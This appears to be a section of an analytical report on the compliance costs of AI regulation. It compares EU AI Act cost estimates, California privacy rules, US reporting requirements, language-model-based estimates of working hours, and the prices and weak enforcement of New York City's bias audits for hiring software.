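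That reply is weak for startups. Renda and colleagues wrote that small and medium-sized firms were less likely to have a quality system already and that the initial expense might keep new companies out of the market. Their €4.4 billion total for the whole economy omits the cost of setting up a quality system. They assume instead that every high-risk product goes through a "type examination", in which an outside body tests a single product for €16,800 to €23,000. But they also say this doesn't seem feasible for software, because the testing bodies lack the expertise and worry about being held liable for defects they miss. If companies had to use quality systems instead, the total would be too low.

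But Mueller's defence makes sense only for his €400,000 figure, not for the €31 billion. The team's figures add up to €31 billion without any money for quality systems, so he can hardly have included that cost in the total.

### Who would pay €400,000

CEPS suspected that the €400,000 was the sum of two of its own figures, €330,000 to set up a quality system and €71,400 to maintain it for a year. It presented this as another case of careless copying and wrote that the original numbers were "actually different". But Renda and colleagues had added up the same costs themselves, and estimated a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees, one product and no quality system. So it was fair for Mueller's report to apply the €400,000 figure to a product that needed such a system.

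The press release was worded less carefully. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller wrote that a "typical" small or mid-sized enterprise that "deploys" a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. But the draft required a quality system only from the provider of a high-risk system, not from a company that deploys it. The €400,000 figure is also the top of a range for a 100-person firm building a quality system from scratch, which isn't a typical case.

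CEPS was defending its own work, and the Center was campaigning against the bill. Haataja and Bryson reviewed both in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They focused mainly on the Commission's figures and listed topics the Commission should explain further, but they also called the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist".

### One firm, several possible bills

Renda and colleagues also gave a formula for smaller companies. It treats all of the yearly upkeep and about half of most set-up costs as fixed, with the rest rising in proportion to the number of employees. The table shows the results for a firm with 50 employees that sells one high-risk product.

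| Situation of the 50-person firm | First year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| No quality system | €216,000–319,000 | €501,000–604,000 |
| Existing system, full upkeep charged | €159,000–202,000 | €445,000–488,000 |
| Existing system, oversight already paid for | €97,000–140,000 | €133,000–176,000 |
| No quality system, no outside audits or review | €156,000–231,000 | €405,000–480,000 |
| Existing system, oversight already paid for, no outside audits or review | €37,000–52,000 | €37,000–52,000 |

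The figure in the last row is probably too low, since somebody would have to spend time on changes to the product or the rules. The five duties would add €29,277 in the first year, or about €146,000 over five years if that cost recurs every year. These totals exclude outside legal advice and any sales lost while the product waited for approval.

Most of the difference between the rows comes from the employee, who costs €62,400 a year. Over five years that is €312,000, more than the highest set-up cost for a firm of this size. A company that could manage with a half-time employee, or share one with another startup, would save far more than it could by finding a cheaper auditor.

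For a firm with ten employees and no quality system, the same formula gives €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year. That is at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the 100-person company. This supports the claim that costs fall harder on small firms, but the difference comes from the team's assumptions about which costs were fixed. The team didn't collect bills from companies of different sizes.

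### Four scenarios for small and medium-sized firms

In *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), the consultancy Intellera tried to correct the official method for smaller companies by modelling one such firm in four ways. The first applied the official method directly, dividing the value of the firm's AI by €170,000 to get a number of products and charging each the standard amount. The second used the firm's research and development spending instead of the value of its AI. The third dropped the percentages and added up the cost of the software development and compliance work the firm would need. The fourth did the same but assumed free or cheaper help from publicly funded support centres (the European Digital Innovation Hubs and the Testing and Experimentation Facilities).

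The first scenario put the cost at about €4 million and the third at €301,200, according to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. With public support, the cost fell to €229,444. The €4 million figure results more from the method than from the law. At the 2021 study's rates of 17% of the AI's value for compliance and another 13.5% for certification, a firm would need about €13 million worth of AI to face that cost. Few small firms own that much, and those that do wouldn't write separate documents for every €170,000 of it.

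The €301,200 figure is more believable and falls within the range that Renda and colleagues gave for firms of 50 to 100 people without a quality system. But Intellera started from the same official model, so the agreement isn't strong independent evidence. The support centres would save the firm €71,756, or 24%. That saving depends on how many companies the centres can serve and whether a startup gets help before it has paid a consultant.

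### The same figures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers and journalists still use the 2021 numbers, usually without the conditions attached to them. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues wrote that compliance could cost "as much as €400,000" for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They used these figures to explain why companies might try to get round the Act. In January 2026, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* gave the same two numbers to argue for automating compliance work. It cited a 2024 article for the €400,000 rather than the original estimate.

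"As much as" and "up to" are accurate, but neither paper mentions alongside the figures that the €400,000 is for the first year of a 100-person company with no quality system, or that the 17% assumes no existing good practice and leaves out lawyers. A founder with eight employees and a founder with an established medical-device business could each mistake €400,000 for their own likely bill.

News reports repeat the figures too. In October 2026, 송 (2026) reported in the Korean article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* that compliance would cost about €29,300 a year per system. This is the 2021 total, rounded up, although the EU had amended the law a few months before the article appeared.

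The old estimates are still in use partly because nothing has replaced them. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet spent a year complying with them, and nobody has measured the cost under the final law. The 2021 team priced an early list of requirements. The final Act also requires a risk management system covering health, safety and fundamental rights, which wasn't a separate item on that list. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that giving fundamental rights the same weight as product safety makes such a system considerably harder to develop. The Act's rules for general-purpose models were added even later, and their cost isn't included in the study. CEPS itself wrote in its reply that the final costs could reasonably be higher or lower.

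One small part of the original list, the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, has applied to companies since 2 August 2026. Renda and colleagues estimated that this would take about ten hours, or €328, which would be easy to check.

### What the 2026 amendments save

The Act as passed in 2024 already gave small firms some relief. They get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it, and national authorities must offer them a dedicated channel for questions. Assessment bodies must also take a small provider's size into account when they set fees, though this doesn't help a company that does its own assessment. Firms with fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in turnover may also run a simplified quality management system, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically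 Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025), so the ten-person firm in the earlier example would narrowly fail to qualify.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed extending the simpler technical documents and lighter penalties that small and medium-sized firms already had to companies somewhat above the EU's size limit for that group. These companies could also use quality systems suited to their size. Providers would no longer have to register a system used in a high-risk area if they concluded that it did only narrow or procedural tasks. The Commission also proposed dropping the general duty to train staff in AI, loosening the rules for monitoring products after sale and opening an EU-wide regulatory sandbox in 2028.

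The Commission estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, public authorities and the public together. Its proposal gave no period for the savings and no separate figure for startups. The Commission made no new impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real alternatives to compare. The supporting analysis often relied on the original 2021 assessment, so the uncertainty in that assessment probably carries over. The Commission consulted companies, including through a panel that received 106 written responses from small and medium-sized firms.

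It gave a better reason for the delay than the headline savings. Technical standards for the high-risk duties weren't ready, and some countries hadn't yet chosen the authorities and assessment bodies that companies would deal with. Companies that started on time might have had to redo their work when the standards appeared.

Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. Besides the delay, the new law simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. However, Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that providers in all eight listed areas of high-risk use still face the same requirements for risk management, data and human oversight.

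The changes disappointed critics who wanted a lighter law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that they only gave the EU more time.

On the 2021 figures, a startup that sells a hiring tool saves €83,200 in salary if it uses the full 16-month delay before appointing someone to run its quality system. It still has to pay to set the system up later, and a company that had already hired that person to meet the original deadline of August 2026 saves much less.

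## Estimates that multiply hours by wages

Several other estimates of what AI rules cost multiply hours by wages, as the EU's 2021 study did. They come from California's privacy regulator, the US Commerce Department, a researcher at an American think tank who got his hours from chatbots, and a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, none of whom timed anyone doing the work.

### California's privacy rules

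The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) published a cost estimate for its privacy rules in August 2024, while they were still a draft. The rules overlap with Colorado's law on automated decisions. A business must write a risk assessment before it uses personal data in certain sensitive ways. If it uses software to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, it must also tell them in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

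Will Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, quotes the agency's figures for a company's first year:

| Duty | Hours | Hourly wage | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | $56.40 | $6,768 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | $91.14 | $21,874–$32,810 |

The $56.40 hourly wage is the simple average of the California wages for an office assistant ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61), so the agency's economists in effect assumed that each would work 40 hours. The $91.14 is a software developer's hourly wage. The economists chose 120 hours after talking to people in the industry. For automated decisions, they relied on their understanding of the rules and on what they had heard about the other duties. They expected each later year to cost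 15% to 30% as much as the first.

The wages used in the estimate are too low. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024) points out that they leave out health insurance, pensions, payroll taxes and overtime, which add 30% or more. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned the review, but this objection is correct. With 30% added, the risk assessment costs about $8,800. The review also notes that the estimate covers programming an opt-out but not running one. A company whose customers opt out needs staff to handle the requests and another way to make each decision, and that cost grows with the number of customers.

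A startup without a compliance officer would have to pay outsiders for these hours. Rinehart repriced the risk assessment at $148 an hour, a crowdsourced rate for cybersecurity consultants, and got $17,760. He used $395 an hour for programming, which would bring the automated-decision work to between $94,800 and $142,200. That seems high for adding notices and opt-out forms to a website, and a startup that builds software can usually do this part itself.

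The estimate uses the same 120 hours for every company, although the rules require a separate risk assessment for each sensitive use of data or group of similar uses. A startup with one product may need only one assessment, while a large retailer could need a dozen. Treating the cost as fixed therefore probably exaggerates large companies' advantage.

For yearly cybersecurity audits, a separate part of the same rules, the agency did vary the cost by size:

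| Yearly revenue | Hours | Hourly rate | First audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $100 million | 750 | $75 | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1,000 | $150 | $150,000 |
| Above $1 billion | 1,250 | $290 | $362,500 |

A company with $28 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the first audit, and a company with $1 billion about 0.04%. Audit hours rise by only two thirds from the smallest group of companies to the largest. The difference in dollar cost would be smaller if the agency hadn't assumed that large companies hire more expensive auditors. These figures come from conversations with industry experts and reflect their expectations rather than what companies have paid.

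### What changed in the final rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules in 2025 and won final approval for them that September. Businesses had to start complying with the risk-assessment rules by 1 January 2026, and the duties for automated decisions begin a year later, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The smallest companies have until April 2030 for their first cybersecurity audit.

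The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated time for a risk assessment by 10%, to 108 hours, because the agency removed some of the required contents. At the original wage, that costs $6,091. A business can also reuse an assessment it wrote for another state if it adds whatever is missing. An executive must submit a summary of the assessments under penalty of perjury, a phrase that also caused much alarm over SB 1047.

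The rules for automated decisions now apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision. The agency expects them to cover 5,233 companies. Its first estimate, about 30,500, was the average of three scenarios in which the rules covered a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law. *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, reported that the changes would cut the cost of these rules by 83%. The number of companies also fell by 83%, so the cost per covered company apparently didn't change. Dividing the agency's new ten-year total of $448 million by 5,233 gives about $85,600 per company, roughly three times the first-year cost.

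Together, the rules would cost businesses an estimated $4.8 billion over ten years, about half the earlier estimate of $9.7 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the new total and the rules on automated decisions for only 9%, so $4.8 billion is a poor estimate of the cost of regulating AI.

The California Privacy Protection Agency expects a small business to pay between $6,058 and $36,950 at first. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which officials signed in August and September 2025, gives a slightly higher maximum of $38,225, followed by $16,377 a year. The $6,058 matches the average cost of some general updates to privacy notices and websites (about $317 million spread over all 52,326 businesses), not the cost of a risk assessment. At the agency's own hours and wages, a startup that makes automated decisions would pay between $34,000 and $45,000 for those updates, a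 risk assessment and the automated-decision work. The official maximum may therefore be too low for the small companies that rely most on AI.

Much larger totals circulated before the agency narrowed the rules. Rinehart estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years using the state's numbers, and up to $210 billion if every business complied at market rates. The lower range doesn't follow from the numbers he quotes, which are $835 million for the first year and no more than $250 million for each later year. Those add up to at most about $3.1 billion over ten years, even before discounting.

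The official estimate of benefits has a similar problem. Genest and Williams found that the agency had taken a simple average of yearly growth rates in cybercrime losses and then compounded it. Correcting this cut the forecast of reported losses for 2036 from $105 billion to $9 billion. The agency later raised its estimate of the rules' benefits in the tenth year from $66 billion to $111 billion, so it evidently didn't accept the correction.

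### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered the companies behind the most advanced AI models and the largest computing clusters, which makes it much closer to SB 53 than California's privacy rules are. It would have required these companies to report to the bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

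The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. Rinehart divided the hours by 15 to get 333 per company. If only five companies had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each. The bureau gave no cost in dollars, but 333 hours would cost $33,300 at $100 an hour and about $167,000 at $500 an hour.

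The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations replied that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of Pundi X, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even the lower figure would be more than $1,700 an hour if spread over 333 hours, so she must have assumed many more hours. Her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she may have little experience of training frontier models.

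Federal agencies have to make such estimates whenever they collect information from the public, and their record is poor. In *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 200 estimates, the 50 largest from each of four agencies. It found that 76 never converted hours into dollars. Of 119 estimates for work that employees would do, 84 left out benefits such as insurance and paid leave, the same omission as in California. One estimate understated the cost by as much as $270 million, and another overstated the time by more than 12 million hours. The agencies' reviewers and the White House budget office had missed both mistakes.

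When agencies had no data on how long a task took, they relied on professional judgement. For example, the Food and Drug Administration first assumed that a pharmacist needed five seconds to give a patient a leaflet about a medicine. A distributor wrote that some pharmacists would have to print the leaflet first, and officials changed the figure to three minutes. Such corrections were rare. The paperwork showed that an agency had consulted the public about the hours, beyond publishing the official notice, in only 6 of the 200 cases.

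The Commerce Department wasn't among the four agencies, and GAO mostly checked methods and arithmetic, not how long the work took. The errors went in both directions, so they don't show that official estimates are generally too low, but they are a good reason to treat 333 hours as a guess that could be several times too high or too low.

### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart distrusted the official figures and looked for an alternative. In March 2025 he told three language models to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rules, and asked each how many hours the work would take. Their answers for the first year were:

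| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department, reporting | 333 | 280 | Grok 380, Claude 1,140 |

He concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the officials did. Claude's first-year estimates were consistently much higher and Grok's usually were, but ChatGPT's were often below the official figure. The models agreed more about later years. All three estimated that keeping a risk assessment up to date would take 40 to 240 hours a year, more than the 18 to 36 that California had assumed.

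In June 2025, Rinehart applied the method to New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimated that compliance would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart described the first-year work as effectively a full-time job, though at 2,000 working hours a year the range equals about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time jobs.

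The draft applied to models that cost $100 million or more to train, so that is a natural sum to compare the hours with:

| Hourly cost | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $107,000 (0.1% of $100 million) | $281,000 (0.3%) |
| $500 | $535,000 (0.5%) | $1,405,000 (1.4%) |

The $100 rate is about what a lawyer in California earns an hour, excluding benefits, and $500 would fit a mix of senior engineers and outside counsel. The most expensive case adds only 1.4% to the cost of training. An auditor's fee might be an additional cost, since the models estimated hours of work.

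New York never put that draft into force. It would have required regular third-party audits, which the final act does not. Most of the remaining duties now apply only to companies with revenue above the act's threshold, for which $1.4 million is at most 0.3% of annual sales. The estimate of 1,070 to 2,810 hours is therefore out of date, and it isn't clear how much lower a new one would be.

Even if all the models had given the same number, it wouldn't have been a measurement, because their answers share an error. Averaging the four answers reduces only the errors particular to each model. Suppose the work really takes 800 hours, but all the models overestimate it by about 600 because they learned from the same law-firm articles, which make new statutes sound demanding. Their answers will cluster around 1,400 hours, and the close agreement will look like confirmation. Having the models answer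 as compliance officers may also raise their estimates, since compliance officers have reasons to describe the job as large.

Rinehart acknowledged that the models disagreed, and he took the wide range of their estimates as a sign that the law was unpredictable. It could equally mean that the method is unreliable. In March he had treated the models' agreement about later years as evidence that official cost estimates were too low, so he used both agreement and disagreement as arguments against the rules.

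In September, Rinehart (2025) repeated the exercise for AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions. *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* used four language models, each with its own wage assumptions. Gemini assumed $150 to $250 an hour and Claude about $85 to $110. Grok listed four types of staff whose weighted average wage is about $80 an hour, but used $65 and $70 in its calculations. The estimated ten-year cost for one company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Part of that gap is real, because the lower figure is for a company that uses an automated decision system and the higher one is for a company that develops it.

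Rinehart's total for the whole economy was trillions of dollars, even when he assumed that only 5% of businesses would have to comply. He called these numbers rough and expected them to be too high. He also published the transcripts and marked where the models had miscalculated, which makes his work easier to check than most official estimates.

The method could become useful if somebody tested it. A researcher could ask models to estimate how long taxpayers spend on their returns and compare the answers with the Internal Revenue Service's annual survey of taxpayers. GAO found that the IRS was the only one of the four agencies to collect original data of this kind. The research that inspired Rinehart, which used long interviews with 1,052 people, did measure how well the models reproduced their answers.

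### The Future Society's estimate for large models

In December 2023, as EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the non-profit The Future Society estimated what the strictest proposal for general-purpose models would cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost for a model trained with 10^24 operations at about €824,000:

| Item | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
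| Internal testing | Five extra staff for three months, on San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year | €362,500 |
| External testing | Ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fees, a month of staff support, and a 10% chance of having to repeat it | €101,162 |
| Documents and quality management system | Figures from the EU's 2021 study, the same for every model | €360,000 |

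Larger models cost more to test. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, The Future Society assumed more than five months of internal testing, three months of external testing and a 90% chance of failing the first time. These assumptions raised its estimate of the total cost to €1.4 million, about 70% more than for a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power.

The Future Society described the costs as negligible, at 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26. It also recommended rules stricter than those then under negotiation. Some of its assumptions raised the estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, which are two or three times European ones, and it counted a new quality system for each model, though a company that trains several wouldn't need one each time. But it left out the duties it didn't consider new, the yearly upkeep of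 the quality system, and the checks on training data that the proposal required.

The assumptions about investment matter more. For a 10^24 model, The Future Society counted €60.7 million of investment, of which €19.3 million was for chips, other hardware and electricity. It assumed the developer would buy all the hardware new and that the hardware would have no value afterwards. The other €41.4 million was a year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff, and it used the same figure for models of every size. Because of that salary figure, compliance costs could not exceed 2% of the investment in a 10^24 model, even if computing were free.

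A startup that trains a 10^24 FLOP model today would rent chips and have far fewer people. The table uses Epoch AI's formula with the same illustrative figures as for SB 1047's thresholds, $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation. It converts the compliance costs at The Future Society's exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro.

| Training operations | Compliance cost | Share of investment, according to The Future Society | Rented computing | Compliance cost compared with computing |
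|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.89 million | 1.34% | $1.6 million | 55% |
| 10^25 | $1.06 million | 0.42% | $16 million | 6.6% |
| 10^26 | $1.53 million | 0.07% | $160 million | 1.0% |

The last column leaves out salaries, so it overstates the burden. If the startup also spent $3 million on engineers, compliance costs would equal 19% of its spending on a 10^24 model, which is still fourteen times The Future Society's percentage.

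The final Act requires much less for models of this size. A model trained with 10^24 operations is below the threshold for systemic risk, so it normally needs no special safety testing, and its provider needs no quality management system. The only remaining item on The Future Society's list is technical documentation, at €20,000 to €30,000, or at most 2% of the $1.6 million computing cost. The estimate doesn't cover the copyright policy or the summary of training data. For a model well above 10^25 operations, safety testing is compulsory, so the estimate is more relevant, though it still includes a quality system that the final rules don't require.

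### What to compare the cost with

The same bill can be trivial or ruinous depending on the denominator. The Future Society's estimate for a 10^24 model, about $890,000, shows how far the choice can move a percentage:

| Compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's yearly revenue | $500 million | 0.2% |
| A well-funded startup's investment | $300 million | 0.3% |
| The Future Society's investment in the model | $66 million | 1.4% |
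| A small startup's funding round | $3 million | 30% |
| A small startup's yearly revenue | $2 million | 45% |
| Rented computing for the model | $1.6 million | 55% |

Supporters of regulation usually express compliance costs as a share of training costs, while opponents use a share of a small firm's revenue. Comparing with training costs helps predict whether a law will stop a company from building a particular model. It is a poor guide to whether a startup can pay, which depends on how much cash it has left when the bill is due. The Future Society's estimate for a 10^25 model is less than 1% of the $150 million that Reflection, a startup, pays for computing each month.

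The estimated hours can also be compared with a company's total working time, without choosing a wage. A startup with ten employees works about 20,000 hours a year, so the 2,810 hours in the RAISE Act estimate would take 14% of them. At a laboratory with 1,000 employees, the share would be 0.14%. A dollar figure doesn't show this difference, because multiplying hours by a wage assumes that a company can buy exactly the hours it needs. A small startup may instead have to take its best engineer off the product for several months.

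But a percentage is meaningful only if the law requires that company to do that work. Neither the 2,810 hours nor the $890,000 would normally apply to a small startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

California's privacy rules apply to some small companies. Suppose a startup with $1 million in revenue sells or shares the personal data of 150,000 households and uses software to decide who gets a loan. The agency's maximum estimate for a small business, $38,225 in the first year, would be 3.8% of the startup's revenue. The same bill would be 0.14% of revenue for a company with $28 million in revenue. The startup's bill is less than 3% of the highest estimate for the RAISE Act, but that estimate would be a smaller share of revenue for any company with the act's main duties.

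## What audits, consultants and lawyers cost

Most firms that sell compliance work don't publish their prices, so a startup has to ask for a quote. The main exception is the bias audit that New York City requires for some hiring software, which a few auditors sell as a standard package. This audit is much simpler than a safety audit of a frontier model, but the law has applied for more than three years, so there are records of what companies did.

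### The prices that sellers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that ranks job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare its results by sex and race every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

AI Audits USA, which sells these audits, says prices usually start at $1,500 to $2,000 for one tool. SOMA lists $9,000 for an audit and the public posting, completed in 21 days. Both figures come from advertisements, and a low starting price may leave out work the customer needs. AI Audits USA also tells customers they need a new audit after any significant change to the tool. The summary in law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions only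 the yearly audit, so a buyer should check whether an extra audit is required before paying for one.

The most traceable rates for lawyers are the €250 to €1,600 an hour (about $270 to $1,730) that Renda and colleagues collected for the EU's 2021 cost study. Until the high-risk duties start, the study is also the main source for what EU-approved assessment bodies might charge. Its figures range from €16,800 for testing one product to as much as €65,100 for auditing a quality management system.

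*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives €7,500 as the cost of assessing one AI system, but it cites a 2021 study for that figure. The amount matches the top of that study's range for an outside review of a product's documents.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has no comparable public price. A certifier checks the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures, not whether a particular model is safe. None of the main state and EU laws requires the certificate, so a startup would normally buy it because a customer asked for it. Safety evaluations of large models have no traceable price either. The Future Society's figure of €101,162 for external testing was a forecast based on assumed day rates.

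### A first-year budget for a 20-person company

Suppose a startup with 20 employees sells employers in New York City one tool for ranking job applicants. The law makes the employer, not the startup, responsible for the audit. But Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told the trade publication CFO (2023) that a smaller employer should "push back the requirements on the vendor", because the employer won't have enough data for a real audit. The budget is based on the assumption that the startup agrees to pay.

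| Item | Price used | Assumed amount | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | $1,500 (AI Audits USA) to $9,000 (SOMA) | One tool | $1,500–9,000 |
| Outside lawyer | $270–1,730 an hour (Renda and colleagues, 2021) | 40 hours | $10,800–69,100 |
| Consultant to prepare data and documents | $148 an hour (Rinehart's crowdsourced rate for cybersecurity consultants, 2025) | 40 hours | $5,900 |
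| Employees' time | – | – | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if a customer wants one | No traceable price | – | Unknown |
| Safety evaluation of a large model | – | Not required | None |
| Total of the known items | | | $18,200–84,000 |

Legal fees make up 59% of the lower total and 82% of the higher one. The forty hours of legal work is a guess, and each additional ten hours would add $2,700 to $17,300. For this startup, the price of the audit matters less than the number of legal questions it has to ask. The known items would use up 0.6% to 2.8% of a $3 million funding round.

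The audit bill also depends on how many customers can share an audit. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. A $9,000 audit shared by 30 customers works out to $300 per customer, but if each insists on its own $1,500 audit, the startup pays $45,000.

Selling in Europe would require a much larger budget, because on the 2021 estimates a quality management system alone would cost more than everything in the table.

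### What a bias auditor calculates

Suppose 400 men and 250 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 60 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 30% and 24%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool with a bad result as long as it publishes the figures.

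The calculations take minutes once the data is in a table, but the data can be hard to get. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits or knew the law well. Several said that software vendors withheld data to protect their products, or that confidentiality agreements limited access to it. One auditor's client had no data on gender, so it assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the US population is.

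Missing data can make the result almost meaningless. In the example, suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 60 of 300 women, or 20%. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, it selected 110 of 300 women, or 37%. With the men's rate still at 30%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.22.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it in the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

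About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one of them a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit should be cheap, but it doesn't show how the tool treats people.

### Who counts as an auditor

Unlike financial auditors, who need a licence and check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, AI auditors in New York City need no licence, and the rules leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

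The people Groves and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. They disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only prepared a client's data for an audit, while others carried out the audit, advised on how to reduce bias, or certified that somebody else had audited the tool properly. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer's own company, which considered itself independent.

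Two interviewees found broader advice on AI more lucrative than the audit alone. A firm therefore has a reason to sell the audit cheaply and earn its money from consulting, which may partly explain the $1,500 starting price. It also has a reason not to upset the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no equally detailed rule.

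### When a shortage of auditors raises prices

Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 auditors had produced all the published reports, and three firms had produced 56% of them. Advertised prices are low despite the small number of sellers, probably because the required calculation is simple and few employers are buying audits.

A shortage would matter more for audits of frontier models, which take rarer skills. Suppose ten teams can each audit four developers a year, and a new law requires 50 developers to be audited within a year. Ten of them can't get an audit on time, so the developers bid against each other, and the richest are likely to win. Higher fees will eventually attract new auditors, but training them could take years.

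The number of developers a law covers matters as much as the number of auditors. If it covers only five or six companies, ten audit teams are plenty.

### How few employers in New York posted an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether employers were following Local Law 144. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked for the audit report and the notice telling candidates about the tool.

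| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore disagree about whether they are covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or was never covered.

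The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. That avoids the audit fee, but the employer may have to pay recruiters for more hours.

The study has limits. It began less than four months after the law took effect, and most of the sample came from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Some notices may also have reached candidates only after they applied. But the number of published audits stayed small. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. At the advertised prices of $1,500 to $9,000, all 116 together would have cost between $174,000 and about $1 million.

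Actual spending was probably higher, since several auditors told the researchers about clients that paid for an audit and then kept it private. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help somebody sue for discrimination, so a lawyer may consider it less risky not to publish. A few companies spent money without having to. Five of the first 19 public audits came from software vendors, which the law doesn't cover, and one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

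Weak enforcement made it safer for companies to disclose nothing. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If fines were the only concern, a $9,000 audit would be worth buying if the chance of paying a full year's maximum fine were above 1.6%. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the right department.

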